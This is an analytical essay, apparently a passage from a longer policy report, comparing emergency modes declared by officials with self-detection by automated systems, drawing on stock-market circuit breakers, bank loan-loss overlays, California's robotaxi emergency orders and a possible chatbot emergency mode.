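Stock exchanges use fixed thresholds, rather than an official's judgement, to halt trading. If the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3:25 pm, trading stops across US stock exchanges for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% before that time brings another 15-minute pause, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Exchanges used the 7% halt on four days in March 2020. Every firm received the same signal at the same time, without having to decide whether its own data had become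 strange.

A badly chosen threshold can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading when its main index fell 5% and ended trading for the day when it fell 7%. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, and the regulator suspended the rule. The two limits were so close that traders probably rushed to sell before the index reached the second one.

Banks used a slower form of override in 2020. Their models estimated loan losses from economic forecasts, and the pandemic made those estimates unreliable, so managers added "overlays", which are judgement-based adjustments to the models' results. Suppose a model predicts that 4% of 1,000 borrowers will default, at a loss of $6,000 each, or $240,000 in total. If 200 of the borrowers work in restaurants that have just closed, a manager might assume that 20% of them will default. This raises the expected loss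 to $432,000 without anyone having to retrain the model or wait to see who defaults.

Supervisors also gave banks common instructions. In March 2020, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority told banks in a letter that a payment holiday should not automatically count as a sign of a riskier loan. Many banks then changed the way they interpreted this misleading input.

Judgement can be wrong too. Many large banks released part of their reserves in 2021, after government support had kept defaults lower than they had feared. Overlays also let managers choose a convenient number, so a bank should record who set each one, why, and when it expires.

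### Declared modes compared with self-detection

| | Declared from outside | Detected by the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can come before the first unusual input, but waits for someone to act | Seconds or days for a large change in inputs; no warning if only outcomes change |
| Coverage | Every system the declaration reaches | Only systems whose own data change |
| False alarms | Probably rarer, but each can affect a whole fleet | More frequent, but often limited to one system |
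| Communications | Needed to deliver the order | Not needed to detect a change, but often needed to get help |
| Accountability | A named sender and a time | Shared among the designer, the operator and whoever set the threshold |

The false alarm row makes declaration look better than it is. If each of 800 cars wrongly stops for two minutes once a week, the fleet loses about 230 car-minutes a day. One mistaken order that stops every car for two hours loses 96,000 car-minutes, as much as 14 months of those individual stops. Orders limited to small areas avoid most of this loss.

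The clearest advantage of declaring an emergency from outside is probably accountability. A time-stamped order records who acted and when, and if no order was issued, it is clear who failed to issue one. When a thousand models each fail to raise an alarm, it is much harder to say whose job it was to notice.

### How declarations fail

Officials can act late even when a problem is well known. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order followed new encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 and came more than four months after Waymo had recalled its cars over construction sites.

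Some crises have no obvious declarer. Nobody had the job of announcing that American mortgage records no longer meant what they used to, and California's definition of an emergency excludes slow changes of that kind. For local emergencies, the dispute is often about which level of government should decide. San Diego's transit agency complained that local governments had no say over where driverless cars operate, and cited the San Francisco blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission treated this as a policy question outside its review and approved Waymo's expansion (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The bill in Congress on robotaxis and emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026) would apply nationwide, so it could help in states like Texas.

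A declaration also needs a working network. SFMTA pointed out that California's draft rules required backup communications between a company and its cars, but not between emergency crews and the company. Each car could switch to its emergency rules if it hasn't received an "all normal" message for ten minutes. An ordinary network failure would then put a whole fleet into emergency mode, so the emergency rules would have to let the cars keep moving.

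Fake orders are a harder problem, because checking the sender takes time. The California law allows messages by "commonly available communication methods" and specifies no check on who sent them. Someone could send a fake order to clear a street as a prank, or to keep cars with cameras away from a crime. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that a Waymo car blocked emergency crews for over three minutes during a deadly gas explosion, and that a remote worker delayed acting by asking for an officer's identification. Waymo told KERA News (2026) that the street had stayed clear and other vehicles had passed.

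Companies could avoid most of this delay by checking identities in advance. California already gives a company 30 business days to supply an official with what they need to start sending messages. If the company issued the official a digital key at that stage, software could verify later orders in a second. A key wouldn't stop a genuine official from misusing the power, for example by closing streets around a protest, so someone else should review the log of orders.

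Finally, the prepared rule may not fit the event. California's messages can direct cars to leave or avoid an area. In an evacuation, the city might instead want to send robotaxis into the danger zone to collect people, as Walker Smith and Wansley proposed. A fleet therefore needs several modes, and officials need practice choosing among them.

### Letting the fleet prompt a person

The most promising arrangement combines the two approaches. A surge in the fleet's uncertainty alerts a person, who checks it against outside information and declares the emergency mode. Waymo already has the necessary parts in its surge alert, blackout marking and round-the-clock incident managers.

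In the earlier example, 800 cars normally make about 13 requests a minute, and a blackout raises this to 53. An alarm set at 32 requests in one minute would go off by chance about five times a year, and would almost certainly go off in the first minute of the blackout. A manager could then take a minute to check the power company's outage map. The table shows what happens if the emergency declaration returns each car to its usual one request an hour.

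| Time from surge to declaration | Cars held by then | Further time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | about 60 | about 9 minutes |
| 10 minutes | about 240 | about 29 minutes |
| 55 minutes | about 490 | about 48 minutes |

If a manager can't be sure of answering within two minutes, the alarm could start the mode provisionally and let it lapse after ten minutes unless someone confirms it. This saves time, but a false alarm would briefly change the whole fleet's behaviour.

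The combination can't detect a crisis in which the systems stay confident, such as the new virus that looks like a cold, so officials still need a separate way to declare one. Public officials also won't act on a surge that only the company can see. Sharing a live count of stopped cars with the city's emergency centre would fix that.

### General-purpose AI

None of these rules requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to have an emergency mode. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer. In a serious public security or health crisis, the European Commission can use it to require very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce their contribution to the threat. But the companies choose the measures, so officials have no prepared mode to switch on, and the rule isn't aimed specifically at AI models.

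An emergency mode for chatbots would be harder to define than a street closure. During an epidemic, a health agency might ask providers to stop their chatbots from suggesting doses of an unproven drug and to show the agency's current advice. Providers could do this within minutes by changing the model's standing instructions. But a model used in a hundred countries would receive orders from many governments, and some would treat criticism of them as an emergency. A mode that only adds official information to answers would be easier to defend than one that lets officials remove answers.

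### Evidence that would settle the point

California's orders since July 2026 could provide the first good measurements. For each order, a team would record the times of the first 911 call, the message, the company's instruction and the last car's departure. If most areas were clear within five minutes of the call, other states should copy the rule. If dispatchers usually took 20 minutes to send the message, it would hardly help for companies to respond faster, and the dispatch software should propose the order automatically.

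Cities should also run unannounced drills. One drill would use a genuine order, one a fake, and one a genuine order with the mobile network switched off for the test cars. A company would need better checks if it obeyed the fake order, and simpler ones if it rejected a genuine order.

To compare declaration with self-detection, a team could find the date of the first official warning in past pandemics, blackouts and market crashes, then replay the records through drift detectors set to a tolerable false alarm rate. If the official warning usually came first, operators should spend more on connecting their systems to public alerts. If the detectors usually raised an alarm first, officials should receive those alarms directly. The team should also count the crises in which neither gave a useful warning, since a combined system would have missed those too.
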